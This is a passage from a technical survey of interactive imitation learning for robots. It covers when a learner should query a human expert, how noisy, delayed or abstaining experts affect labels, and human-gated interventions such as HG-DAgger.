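DAgger collects an expert label in every state the learner reaches, including the many states where the learner already acts correctly. Query-based imitation collects one only when the learner is unsure. DAgger's guarantee does not cover choosing states by their difficulty, but skipping a state does no harm if the learner would have picked the clean expert's action there. It is hard to recognise such states without querying the expert.

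### Three practical rules

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict the learner's mistakes. Their method, SafeDAgger, starts from states the expert has already labelled. A state counts as unsafe if the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the expert's exceeds a threshold τ. The second network, a classifier, learns to recognise unsafe states without using the expert's action as an input. The learner then drives while the classifier rates the state as safe, and the expert takes over when it does not. Only the unsafe states need labels, and SafeDAgger retrains both networks after each round.

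Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. They set τ so that about a fifth of the initial states were unsafe. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger and DAgger each trained on 70,000 new labels, but DAgger's came from a random sample of the states it had visited. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly on the test tracks, while DAgger's improved much more slowly. Labels for hard states therefore improved the policy more than labels for random states, at least when the expert labels hard states as accurately as easy ones.

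Comparing the learner's action with the expert's can mislead, because an untrained learner sometimes matches the expert by chance. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore also measures the learner's uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same task and computes the variance of their actions. Near labelled states the actions are similar because the networks have all fitted the same data, but far from those states they can differ. The learner may act only if the variance is below one threshold and the networks' average action is within a second threshold of the expert's. The method was designed for safety, and as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, it requires the expert to supply an action at every step. But the variance test also works alone, and the learner then needs the expert only where the variance is high.

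On a simulated pendulum, with a control formula as the expert, the doubt rule let the learner act only near labelled states. Comparing actions also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action happened to match the expert's. On a simulated running robot, with a trained policy as the expert, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. The doubt rule relies on the assumption that familiar states are safe, which Menda and colleagues acknowledge can fail when the expert must often pass close to danger.

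With a human expert, the number of interruptions matters as well as the number of labels. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden of an attempt as

burden = L·C + D

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, D is the number of actions the human takes, and L is the time one switch costs, in units of one action. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. At L = 10, that is 220 against 60.

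SafeDAgger tends to produce short interventions, because its classifier soon rates the state as safe again and then changes its rating a few steps later. LazyDAgger starts help when the predicted difference between the robot's proposed action and the human's action exceeds a high threshold, and ends it when the actual difference falls below a lower one. The robot can measure the actual difference while the human is in control. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's commands so that the data cover more states.

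On three simulated robots with trained policies as experts, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. But SafeDAgger burdened the expert less on the second robot if a switch took as much effort as fewer than 4.3 actions, and on the third if it took as much as fewer than 7.6.

Hoque and colleagues also tried the rules with a human supervisor, on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy came from 20 demonstrations and did not change during the test, so the experiment measured the effect of help during use, not learning. The robot completed none of ten trials without help, two of ten with SafeDAgger's rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not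 ask for help although its action was far from the human's. The difference in completed trials is large, though ten trials per rule is a small sample.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, argues that neither doubt nor a difference in actions measures how much a mistake would matter. A gripper moving through free space can differ a lot from the human's choice without harm, while a familiar state, such as the moment before a grasp, may allow almost no error. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state. It asks for help if the state is unfamiliar or the chance is low, with thresholds derived from a budget that the human sets. The survey *Physical AI* warns more generally that although fewer interventions demand less of the human, withholding help that the robot needs can endanger safety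 or the task.

The expert takes control under all these rules except the form of the doubt rule in which the expert only provides labels. Slips made while in control can do some of the same harm as slips in demonstrations. The noise LazyDAgger adds differs from these slips because the recorded label is still the action the human intended.

### The test in SAGE

None of these rules comes with a proof that the states it skips are safe to skip. Sekhari and colleagues prove this for SAGE, an algorithm for single decisions, and extend the proof to whole tasks in RAVIOLI, the interactive algorithm from the previous section.

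Take two actions, left and right, and let f⋆(s) be the probability that the expert says "right" in state s minus the probability of "left". The sign of f⋆(s) gives the clean expert's action, and its size |f⋆(s)| is the margin, which equals 1 − 2η_s. The learner has a set F of candidate models, one of which is f⋆. In each round t it sees a state s and proceeds as follows:

1. It fits a model f_t to all the answers so far.
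2. It keeps every model in F that is still consistent with those answers. A model is consistent if its predictions in the states the learner has asked about are close to the fitted ones, with the squared differences adding up to less than a fixed limit.
3. It finds w, the largest difference between f_t(s) and any consistent model's prediction for s.
4. It asks the expert if |f_t(s)| ≤ w. Otherwise it takes the action that f_t favours.

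Suppose f_t(s) = 0.5, which means the learner expects "right" 75% of the time. If w = 0.3, every consistent model predicts a value between 0.2 and 0.8. All these values favour "right", so a label would not change the choice. If w = 0.6, a consistent model could predict −0.1, which favours "left", so the learner asks.

With high probability, f⋆ is among the consistent models throughout. When it is, f_t and f⋆ have the same sign whenever the learner does not ask, so the learner takes the clean expert's action and the missing label causes no mistake.

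### Why the margin enters squared

Let K_m be the number of rounds in which the margin is m or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that for every m > 0

regret ≤ m·K_m + log|F| / m

queries ≤ K_m + E·log|F| / m²

where E is the eluder dimension, explained below. Regret here is how much more often the learner disagrees with the expert's labels than the clean policy does.

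The first bound holds because the fitting method keeps the sum of squared differences between f_t and f⋆, over all the states the learner asks about, to order log|F|, however long training lasts. If the learner picks the wrong action where the margin exceeds m, then f_t and f⋆ have opposite signs and differ by more than m, which can happen at most about log|F|/m² times.

For the second bound, suppose the learner asks in a state with a margin above m. The learner's fitted value there is at most w, and f⋆ lies within w of that value, so the margin is at most 2w. Hence the learner asks in such a state only while w is at least m/2. The eluder dimension bounds how often new states can leave that much uncertainty.

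Russo and Van Roy introduced this quantity in 2013. It measures how many times in a row a new state can surprise the learner, given what it knows about the earlier ones. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some model nearly matches f⋆ on all the previous states but differs from f⋆ by more than a set amount on that one. If the right action depends on a weighted sum of ten measurements, E is about ten, because answers in ten sufficiently different states largely determine the weights. If the answer in each state is unrelated to the answers in the others, E can be as large as the number of states, and the learner has to ask in each of them.

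Sekhari and colleagues prove that some such dependence is unavoidable. They describe a set of √N models for which any method making fewer than √N queries over N rounds has regret of at least √N on some problem, up to constants.

If the margin never falls below m, the number of queries is at most of order E·log|F|/m², so halving m quadruples the bound. The square arises for the same reason that it takes about 1/m² tosses to tell a coin that favours heads by a margin m from one that favours tails by the same margin. With a million models and E = 10, the formula gives about 380 queries at η = 0.2 (a margin of 0.6), about 1,500 at η = 0.35 (a margin of 0.3), and nearly 14,000 at η = 0.45 (a margin of 0.1).

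### From single decisions to whole tasks

RAVIOLI runs a copy of this procedure for each of the T steps of a task. The learner acts, and asks the expert about any step that fails the test. If the clean expert would never pass through a state with a margin below m, the total number of queries over all attempts is at most of order

T² · E · log|F| / m²

when the steps have equally large sets of models. The total cost the learner adds, over all attempts together, has the same form without E.

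The clean expert's path is enough because the learner visits the same states as the clean expert until its first mistake. The learner can make that first mistake only at a step where it asked the expert, so with a clear margin, first mistakes happen at most about log|F|/m² times for each step of the task. After a first mistake, the learner may reach states where the expert is very unsure, but that attempt adds at most T to the total loss and triggers at most T queries.

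For the arm, with T = 100, a million models, E = 10 and a margin of 0.6, the bound is about 3.8 million queries. DAgger makes 100 queries per attempt, so it would reach that number after 38,000 attempts, and the theorem guarantees a saving only beyond that point. The saving then grows, because the bound stays fixed apart from logarithmic factors while DAgger's total keeps rising. This saving relies on an expert who never changes, because a learner that has stopped asking will not detect a change.

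The algorithm is also hard to run because finding w requires searching all consistent models, which Sekhari and colleagues consider intractable except in simple cases such as linear models.

They therefore tested an approximation on cartpole, a simulated task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The expert followed a trained policy with a perfect score of 500 while the cart was within two units of the centre, and acted randomly beyond that. To estimate w, they trained a network to differ as much as possible from the current one in the present state, with a penalty for differing from it in states already queried. A small penalty mostly gave poor results, while larger ones all worked about equally well.

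The selective learner took more attempts than DAgger to reach a good score but made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it did better than a version that asked at every step, even when that version received the perfect policy's actions. The result supports asking selectively, but the task suits the theory unusually well. The perfect policy never leaves the central region, so the expert made no errors in any state that a good learner needs to visit.

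### Hard questions get worse answers

Human experts seldom label every state equally well. If the states that confuse the learner also confuse the expert, a rule that queries the expert when the learner is uncertain will select the states with the worst labels.

Suppose the arm passes through 1,000 states. In 900 of them the right move is obvious, and the person mislabels 5%. In the other 100 the gripper hides the mug, and the person mislabels 40%. In a random sample of states, 8.5% of the labels would be wrong. If the learner instead asks about all 100 hard states and only 50 easy ones, about 28% would be wrong, even though the person is just as careful.

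The share also tends to rise during training. By the 1/m² rule, a hard state in this example needs about 20 times as many labels as an easy one, so the learner soon stops asking about easy states and asks mostly about hard ones. Engineers who see the labels getting worse may conclude that the expert is tired when only the questions have changed. If they estimate η from randomly chosen states, they will also set the ceiling in an algorithm such as NAILGUN too low. The check from the previous section, showing the expert the same state twice, should therefore use states that the learner asks about.

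The strength of the effect depends on whether people and learners find the same states hard. Early in training they often don't, since a new learner is unsure even about states that any person would find easy. But an ensemble tends to disagree in states far from the expert's usual path, where people judge less well, as *LazyDAgger* also notes. The experiments with practical rules don't settle the matter, because they all treat the expert's action as correct.

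### Uncertainty that more labels cannot remove

A learner can be unsure because it has too few labels for a state (epistemic uncertainty) or because the labels conflict (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only the first kind. A network that gives each of two actions a probability of one half may be in either situation. Asking the expert about the same state several times distinguishes the two. If the expert always gives the same answer, the learner was only short of data.

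The rules differ in how they handle a state in which the person says "left" and "right" equally often. If each network estimates the probability of "left", all the estimates will approach one half as labels accumulate, so their variance falls and the learner stops asking. But if engineers compare the actions the networks choose instead of the probabilities, the votes stay split, because each estimate lands slightly above or below one half by chance. With continuous actions, if half the labels go left round an obstacle and half go right, the networks may agree on the average, which leads straight into the obstacle. Menda and colleagues therefore assume an expert who mostly has one preferred action per state.

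SafeDAgger's classifier predicts whether the learner will disagree with the expert's label, so it can count the expert's inconsistency as an error by the learner. Zhang and Cho's threshold corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a human's steering varied around the right angle with a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect learner would differ from the label by more than 0.05 about 62% of the time. The classifier would therefore rate the state as unsafe however well the learner drove.

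If f⋆(s) = 0, SAGE queries the expert at every visit to s for which f⋆ is among the consistent models, because f_t(s) then lies within w of zero. This is why K_m appears in the bound. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) study this behaviour, known as noise-seeking, for single decisions with two possible labels. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, they construct a problem on which every learner that requests a label whenever it can't rule out a margin of zero has an excess error of at least order 1/B. These learners use labels on nearly tied decisions, where either answer is acceptable.

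Their remedy adds a second reason not to ask. From the consistent models the learner computes a range for the probability of one label, say "left":

- If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, the answer is "left" and the learner does not ask.
- If it is 0.2 to 0.7, a label could settle the matter and the learner asks.
- If it is 0.495 to 0.505, the learner knows that the labels are split and does not ask.

The last case applies when the whole range lies within a chosen distance γ of one half, where γ is typically 0.01. On the constructed problems, this learner can reach any desired accuracy with a number of labels that grows only with powers of the logarithm of that accuracy. The number of labels also scales with 1/γ², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.01, so a larger γ saves many labels.

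In the band, where labels are almost evenly split, Zhu and Nowak's learner abstains or picks at random, which hardly changes how often it agrees with the labels. For a robot, this is harmless only if the labels are split because both actions are good. If they are split because the person is guessing how to save a falling mug, one action may be much better than the other, and the cost can be large even though the margin is zero. RAVIOLI's bounds therefore allow a low-margin state on the clean expert's path to add as much as T to the cost, whereas in SAGE it adds at most m. More labels from the same person will not help, but another expert or a trial that shows which action works might.

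### Experts who may say they do not know

An expert who is unsure could also say so. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) analyses an expert who may answer wrongly or decline to answer, and who does both more often near the boundary between two labels. In the simplest case, the state is one number, such as a mug's position. The correct action is "left" on one side of an unknown boundary and "right" on the other, and the learner may ask about any position.

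The algorithm is a binary search that uses both the person's answers and their refusals to answer. It keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and asks repeatedly at its quarter, half and three-quarter points. If most answers at the quarter point are "left", the boundary lies beyond it and the learner discards the first quarter. It does the same if the person declines clearly less often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, since that means the boundary is closer to the midpoint. The algorithm doesn't require the error or refusal rate in advance.

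When an expert is unsure, declining to answer is much less harmful than guessing. Suppose that at distance r from the boundary, a person knows the answer with probability r. If they say "I don't know" the rest of the time, finding the boundary to within r takes about 1/r questions, up to logarithmic factors. If they toss a coin instead, it takes about 1/r². For r = 0.01, that is about 100 questions compared with 10,000. A person who declines gives fewer answers, but all of them are correct. When a person guesses, the probability of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by only 0.01, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this margin.

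Yan and colleagues show that if an expert refuses questions steadily more often towards the decision boundary, the learner can locate the boundary from the refusals alone, however noisy the answers are. If the expert refuses at the same rate throughout a region, as a tired person who skips questions at random would, the refusals there contain no information about where the boundary is.

These results are hard to apply to robotics because the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a state. With seven measurements and a fairly smooth boundary, the bound at a precision of 0.01 is about a million times larger than with one measurement. A robot also can't easily ask about states other than those it reaches or can display. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) takes a more flexible approach, in which the learner estimates the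 unknown refusal rate as it goes and uses the estimate to choose its next question.

An expert's "I don't know" is more useful than a guess only if the interface offers it as an answer and stores it with the state. If the software requires an action every time, the expert has to guess. If it deletes unanswered questions, the learner has no record of where the expert was unsure and may keep asking about the same states.

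## Systematic errors when people label a machine's states

An "I don't know" button helps only with mistakes that people expect they might make. People who label a machine's run also make mistakes they don't notice, and some of these are in the same direction every time.

### Why labelling is harder than doing the task

A person who moves the arm with a game controller doesn't need to know that the mug is 2 cm to the right. They push the stick, watch the gripper move and ease off when it lines up. If the first push is too strong, they see it and correct it with the next. Labelling removes this feedback because the movement the person names never happens, so nothing on the screen shows them if they keep asking for too much.

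The learner's mistakes also lead to unfamiliar states. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that these states can need complicated recoveries, which the person never performs when doing the task themselves. Labelling a live run adds a delay, because the person reacts to what they saw a moment ago. At ten steps a second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds makes every label three steps late. Playing a recording at half speed halves the lag in steps but doubles the viewing time.

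### People who could not reproduce their own movements

Laskey and colleagues measured the effects of these difficulties with a real robot and human teachers. Ten Berkeley students taught a small arm to separate one object from a cluster of four, moving the object's centre at least 10 cm from the others. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract. The learner was a neural network that took images from an overhead camera as input. The students knew robotics but not the algorithms under study.

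After practising both methods, each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the learner's runs, in an order that varied between students. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to enter the rotation and extension the arm should have made, while an overlay showed the size of the movement. Each student trained one policy on 60 demonstrations and another on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs. In 30 test runs per policy, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

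The labels came in only two rounds of 20 runs, so DAgger had little chance to correct its mistakes. Laskey and colleagues also suspected two other causes, harder states and worse labels. On runs held out from each policy's data, the average error was 3.4 mm and 0.014 radians for policies trained with labels, and 2.1 mm and 0.009 radians for those trained on demonstrations alone. Either cause could produce this difference, since inconsistent labels and complicated recoveries are both hard to predict.

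A follow-up test examined the labelling on its own. Five of the students performed the task five times with the controller and then tried to enter the same movements through the labelling interface, so they labelled only states they had reached themselves, with no strange failures among them. The correlation between the movements they made and the ones they entered was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation. A linear relation between the two therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in rotation and only 5% in translation.

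Correlation doesn't change when every label is multiplied by the same positive number, so a student who always entered one and a half times the true movement would have scored 1. The low correlations therefore show that the labels were inconsistent, but not whether the students also over-corrected. Both a steady delay and random slips of the mouse would lower the correlation.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

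Random labeling errors alone should do little lasting damage. Laskey and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a 15-by-15 grid to a goal while avoiding penalty squares. The expert was a program that computed the best moves, and they replaced each of its labels with a random one with probability 0.3. Learners that used deep decision trees still matched the expert's performance, whether they trained on demonstrations or on labels of their own runs, though they needed more data than with clean labels.

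The earlier results on random noise predict this recovery. If the random labels are spread evenly across the five possible actions, the right label has probability 0.76 and each wrong one 0.06, a large margin of 0.70. The noise also could not ruin a demonstration, because it affected only the recorded labels.

A constant error behaves differently. Suppose the arm is 2 cm to the left of the mug, so that the right label is "2 cm to the right". A person's label is the right action plus a constant bias b plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n labels is

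b² + σ²/n

Suppose the correct label is 2 cm and each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the person makes no systematic error, the average of 100 labels is typically within about 0.1 cm of the correct value. If they tend to go 50% too far, the average settles at 3 cm. Going from one label to 100 then reduces the expected squared error only from 2 to 1.01 cm², because averaging doesn't remove the 1 cm systematic error.

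A policy that copies these labels overshoots. A gripper 2 cm to the left moves to 1 cm to the right, then to 0.5 cm to the left, and so on until it settles. If the person asks for more than twice the necessary movement in every state, the swings grow and the gripper never settles.

Averaging labels over many runs doesn't remove the effect of delay either. Suppose the gripper approaches the mug at 1 cm per step and should close when it arrives. A person who reacts three steps late still answers "keep going" when the gripper is at the mug and when it is 1 and 2 cm past it, and first answers "close" at 3 cm. The error repeats in every run, so a policy that agrees with all the labels knocks the mug over. If the person's reaction time varies, more runs will average out the variation but not the typical lag.

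People who take control instead of labelling can also be late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that late interventions can significantly degrade the learned policy. It proposes a remedy that uses rough information about how late each intervention was, because people are often inaccurate when asked for exact numbers.

### Low regret on the wrong branch

Labelling the learner's own runs can fail even when every label is correct, as in the skiing example. Laskey and colleagues describe a similar case where a racing car, trained on a few poor demonstrations, takes a muddy track instead of a paved road at a fork. The expert marks that decision as wrong in every run, but the learner steers correctly on the track, so its regret is low.

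They use a task with three decisions to prove that such a learner can stay on the wrong branch forever. The correct first move is left, but it fails a quarter of the time and leads to the right branch. The correct moves after that are left twice on the left branch and right twice on the right branch. The learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

| Branch reached | Correct labels | Errors of "always left" | Errors of "always right" |
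|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left, left, left | 0 | 3 |
| Right | left, right, right | 2 | 1 |

"Always left" reaches the right branch in a quarter of its runs and averages 0.5 errors per run. "Always right" reaches the right branch every time and makes one error per run, so it is the worse policy. But a learner that starts with "always right" gets data only from the second row of the table. In those states "always right" makes one error and "always left" would make two, so refitting to all the data selects "always right" again. Its regret in these rounds is zero, and more labels will never change the choice.

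The learner makes this bad start if more than three quarters of its first demonstrations take the right branch by mistake. The probability of this is one in four with a single demonstration and about four in ten million with 20, the number used in the robot experiment. A learner trained only on demonstrations recovers from a bad start because most later demonstrations take the left branch.

This failure comes from the slip at the start, the unlucky demonstrations and a set of policies that cannot combine "left at the fork" with "right on the right branch". The labels are all correct. A learner that could represent this combination would follow the label at the fork and leave the wrong branch after one round. In the racing example, an imperfect expert may help to cause the bad start, but the learner's limits prevent it from using the expert's later, correct labels at the fork. A more flexible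 learner would not help if the person mislabelled the fork in every run.

In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a limited policy was enough to hurt DAgger's performance. A robot that became four times heavier in one corner of the space had to reach a target, and the learner had to use a single linear rule everywhere. The demonstrations stayed out of the heavy region, and a learner trained on them matched the computed expert. DAgger's learner entered the region, tried to fit one rule to both kinds of movement, and never matched the expert. On the grid, however, simple linear learners did better with labels than with demonstrations. Labels therefore help a limited learner when they cover states it will keep reaching, and hurt it when they cover states that a good policy would avoid.

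### Learning a person's style

If labelling errors are systematic, a program can learn to predict them and correct the labels before the learner trains on them. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, proposed this under the name MIND MELD. They describe a person's style along two dimensions. An over-corrector turns a steering wheel too far and an under-corrector not far enough, while a delayed teacher turns it too late and an anticipatory one too early. The method works as follows:

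1. A group of people label recorded runs of a simulated car. For these calibration tasks, a planning program has already computed the right steering angle at every moment.
2. A neural network learns to predict the difference between each person's label and the right one. Its inputs are a short sequence of the person's labels and a few numbers that represent their style, which it estimates at the same time.
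3. A new person labels the calibration tasks. The network stays fixed, and the program adjusts only the numbers for the new person's style.
4. When that person teaches a new task, the program adds the predicted difference to each of their labels, and DAgger trains on the result.

The network needs a sequence of labels because a person who reacts late gives their answer to one moment a few steps later. Another part of the network is trained to recover the numbers that describe the person's style from the labels and the predicted difference, which makes the main network use those numbers.

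In the pilot study, 34 people labelled the calibration tasks with a steering wheel. MIND MELD improved their labels by 63% on a calibration task that the network had not trained on. The learned style numbers had correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude with over-correction and delay, but did not correlate significantly with driving experience or personality. These results are better evidence of systematic error than the Berkeley experiment, because no program can predict purely random mistakes. Some of the 63% may still come from ordinary smoothing, since a network given neighbouring labels can also average out random jitter.

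The earlier test used the same 34 people the network had trained on. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) repeated it with 76 people for training and 42 new people. Labels improved by 55% for the training group and 37.6% for the new group. Each of the 42 then taught a simulated car to reach a ball using cloning, DAgger, and DAgger with corrected labels. With corrected labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with plain DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with cloning. The advantage over plain DAgger was larger for people whose labels were more delayed.

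Plain DAgger also brought the car closer to the ball than cloning did, the opposite of the robot arm result. In the driving study, people used the same steering wheel for demonstrations and labels and began with one demonstration instead of 20. Either difference could explain the reversal, so the 40% and 60% from Berkeley don't establish how well human labels work in general.

In her thesis, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schrum (2023) tested how much the personal part of the correction matters. She corrected each person's labels using another participant's style and retrained the car. Its average distance from the ball rose from 20.4 to 22.2, compared with 24.8 for plain DAgger. More than half of the improvement over plain DAgger therefore remained, which suggests that much of what MIND MELD corrects is common to most people.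 The comparison is rough because she retrained the cars on labels that people had already given for runs of a different policy.

Engineers can use the method only where someone knows the right answers to the calibration tasks. A program that can compute those answers doesn't necessarily make the human teacher unnecessary, because it may rely on information the learner lacks. In the driving studies, the planner knew where the obstacles were, while the learner saw only a camera image and the car's own motion. The answers need not be perfect, since Schrum found that MIND MELD still beat DAgger when she shifted them by up to 15%. But each state must have a single right answer. As Schrum and colleagues noted in 2021, one driver may prefer a scenic route and another the fastest one, and the method would treat the first preference as an error. It would also treat a deliberately exaggerated correction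 as an error.

The network also receives only the labels, not the states they belong to. It can correct how far and how promptly someone turns the wheel, but it cannot directly detect that they misjudged the position of an obstacle.

### Asking for something easier than an exact action

Without calibration tasks, engineers can ask people for less precise information. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) let the teacher express preferences or give rewards, because naming the best action is difficult. They convert each kind of feedback into a loss and show that the learner keeps the same regret bounds, but these bounds do not protect the learner against a consistent bias in the person's preferences.

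*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) keeps the correction but treats it as a set of acceptable actions instead of an exact target. Suppose the arm stays still when it should move 2 cm to the right, and the person asks for 3 cm. The learner can treat this as "somewhere to the right", which includes the correct 2 cm move. Later corrections narrow the set. This protects against over-correction as long as the direction is correct. It offers less protection against delay, because a late "keep going" can exclude the correct action.

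### Whether a style lasts

MIND MELD estimates a person's style once and then treats it as fixed. If the style changes, the correction can cause the opposite error. For example, if a person who used to go 50% too far now correctly asks for 2 cm, a correction that still reduces every label by a third turns this into 1.3 cm. Schrum and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they expected styles to change over longer use.

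Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, gave people spoken comments on their labelling, such as "You are over-correcting. Please turn the wheel less." In the first of three driving-simulator studies detailed in Schrum's thesis, 27 people labelled the calibration tasks four times, with helpful comments, misleading ones or none. On the scale of over- and under-correction, those who heard helpful comments moved an average of 0.33 closer to a perfect teacher, those who heard misleading ones moved 0.30 further away, and those who heard none moved by 0.01.

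Repetition alone did not shift the group's average. But the standard deviation of the change was 0.2 even without comments, so either individuals changed by not much less than the effect of the comments, or the measurements were noisy. A correction for one person depends on that person's stability, which a group average can't establish.

In the first study, people who received help only with over-correction became worse at timing. A label correction based on the old style would have been wrong about both over-correction and timing for someone who had followed that advice. In a second study with 39 people, those who received comments on both improved at both.

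For the third study, Schrum trained another network to update a person's style estimate from their new labels, their earlier estimates and the comments they had heard, with no further calibration tasks. Sixty people taught the car three new tasks. On the last task, the car ended closer to the goal for people who heard comments than for those who did not. The updated estimates weakly predicted the car's final distance from the goal (correlation 0.23). The network's training data came from people whose style changed mostly because they were following instructions, so it may not detect a change due to tiredness. People who heard no comments became slightly worse at timing between the first and last calibration, but the difference from the other group was not significant.

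The learner's progress may also change how people correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports on over 1,950 corrections from 60 people during a pick-and-place task. When the robot's movements were predictable or easy to read, people were more sensitive to possible failures by a highly competent robot than by an incompetent one. A person's correction style, measured on a clumsy early policy, may therefore not match how that person corrects a good one. With ten people per condition, the study could have missed smaller effects.

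Most evidence from repeated sessions comes from other forms of teaching. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues had 28 beginners guide a humanoid robot's arm by hand through cleaning tasks in five sessions. Most became faster and more successful with practice. *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* reports large differences in teaching style among 40 people observed across 200 sessions. Neither study tested whether a correction from an early session would still suit the same person later.

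Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, plan to have care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a home. The researchers will measure task performance, trust and workload, but participants will guide the arms by hand instead of labelling the robot's runs. To check whether an earlier label correction still works, engineers could include one calibration task with known answers in every session. If the correction no longer brings a person's labels closer to those answers, they should estimate the labelling style again before using more of that person's labels.

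## Letting the human take control

The Berkeley students made their movements well enough with a controller in hand, but could not enter them correctly from a recording. An intervention lets people teach with the controller. The person watches the learner act, takes over when something goes wrong, drives until the situation is safe and hands control back. The software stores the person's actions as labels. Because each action takes effect, the person gets feedback that they would not get when labelling a recording.

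When the human takes control of the arm, their slips move it, as in a demonstration. But interventions are short. If the chance of a slip at each step is η = 0.05, a ten-step intervention has a 60% chance of containing no slips, compared with 0.6% for a 100-step demonstration.

### HG-DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, built an algorithm on this idea and called it human-gated DAgger. Besides the missing feedback in pure labelling, they objected to DAgger's optional setting in which expert and learner share control at random. The driver's commands then work at some steps and not at others, which feels like a delay in the steering, and people respond by over-correcting or by changing how they drive. HG-DAgger works as follows:

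1. The person demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives while the person watches. The person takes over when they judge that the vehicle has entered an unsafe state.
3. The person drives without interruption until the vehicle is safe, then hands control back. The software records labels only during these stretches.
4. After several runs, the learner adds the new labels to the earlier data and fits a new policy.

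The learner is an ensemble of networks, as in EnsembleDAgger, and the software records how much the networks' actions differ each time the human takes over. The average difference over the last quarter of the takeovers becomes the threshold for risky states, so engineers don't have to guess one.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger with human drivers on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay degraded the drivers' labels, but they did not measure label quality.

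The learned threshold separated safe states from risky ones. The trained policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when simulated runs began below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when they began above it.

The researchers also trained policies on a real car, with the road and the obstacles simulated:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
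|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares how often each policy used each steering angle with how often the human did. The cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre, so one collision and one departure are too few to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

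### What the guarantee no longer covers

DAgger's guarantee depends on how often the learner disagrees with the expert in all the states it reaches by itself. HG-DAgger measures disagreement only in the states where the person was in control. Suppose the person controls 5 of the arm's 100 steps, and the learner comes to match those labels exactly. If the learner is wrong in 10% of the other 95 steps and the person doesn't correct those errors, its overall disagreement rate is 0.095. With u = 2, DAgger's bound then allows an extra cost of 2 × 100 × 0.095 = 19, even though HG-DAgger's loss is zero.

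Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) proved in *Expert Intervention Learning* that low regret in HG-DAgger guarantees only that the learner imitates the person's recoveries well, so it may still need rescuing every time. In their example, the learner reaches a fork where left leads to a bad state and right to a safe one. It goes left, and the person takes over and shows the way out. The data contain the way out but no label for the fork, because the learner was driving there. A policy that goes left and then copies the recovery perfectly therefore has zero loss.

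The example omits HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations, which would normally show the right turn at the fork. In practice, the gap matters for states that the demonstrations miss and the learner passes through before the person reacts. Takeovers also prevent the data from showing what would have happened without them. If the person always catches the mug before it tips, the data contain no tipped mugs, and the arm will first encounter one when nobody is there to help.

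### When people step in

Which states receive labels now depends on the person's attention, reaction time and tolerance for risk. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a computed expert that supervised a model car. A strict expert had to supply more labels because the learner seldom got into difficulties it could learn from. A very tolerant expert hardly ever intervened, and the learner failed to learn. A moderate tolerance gave the best policy with the least help.

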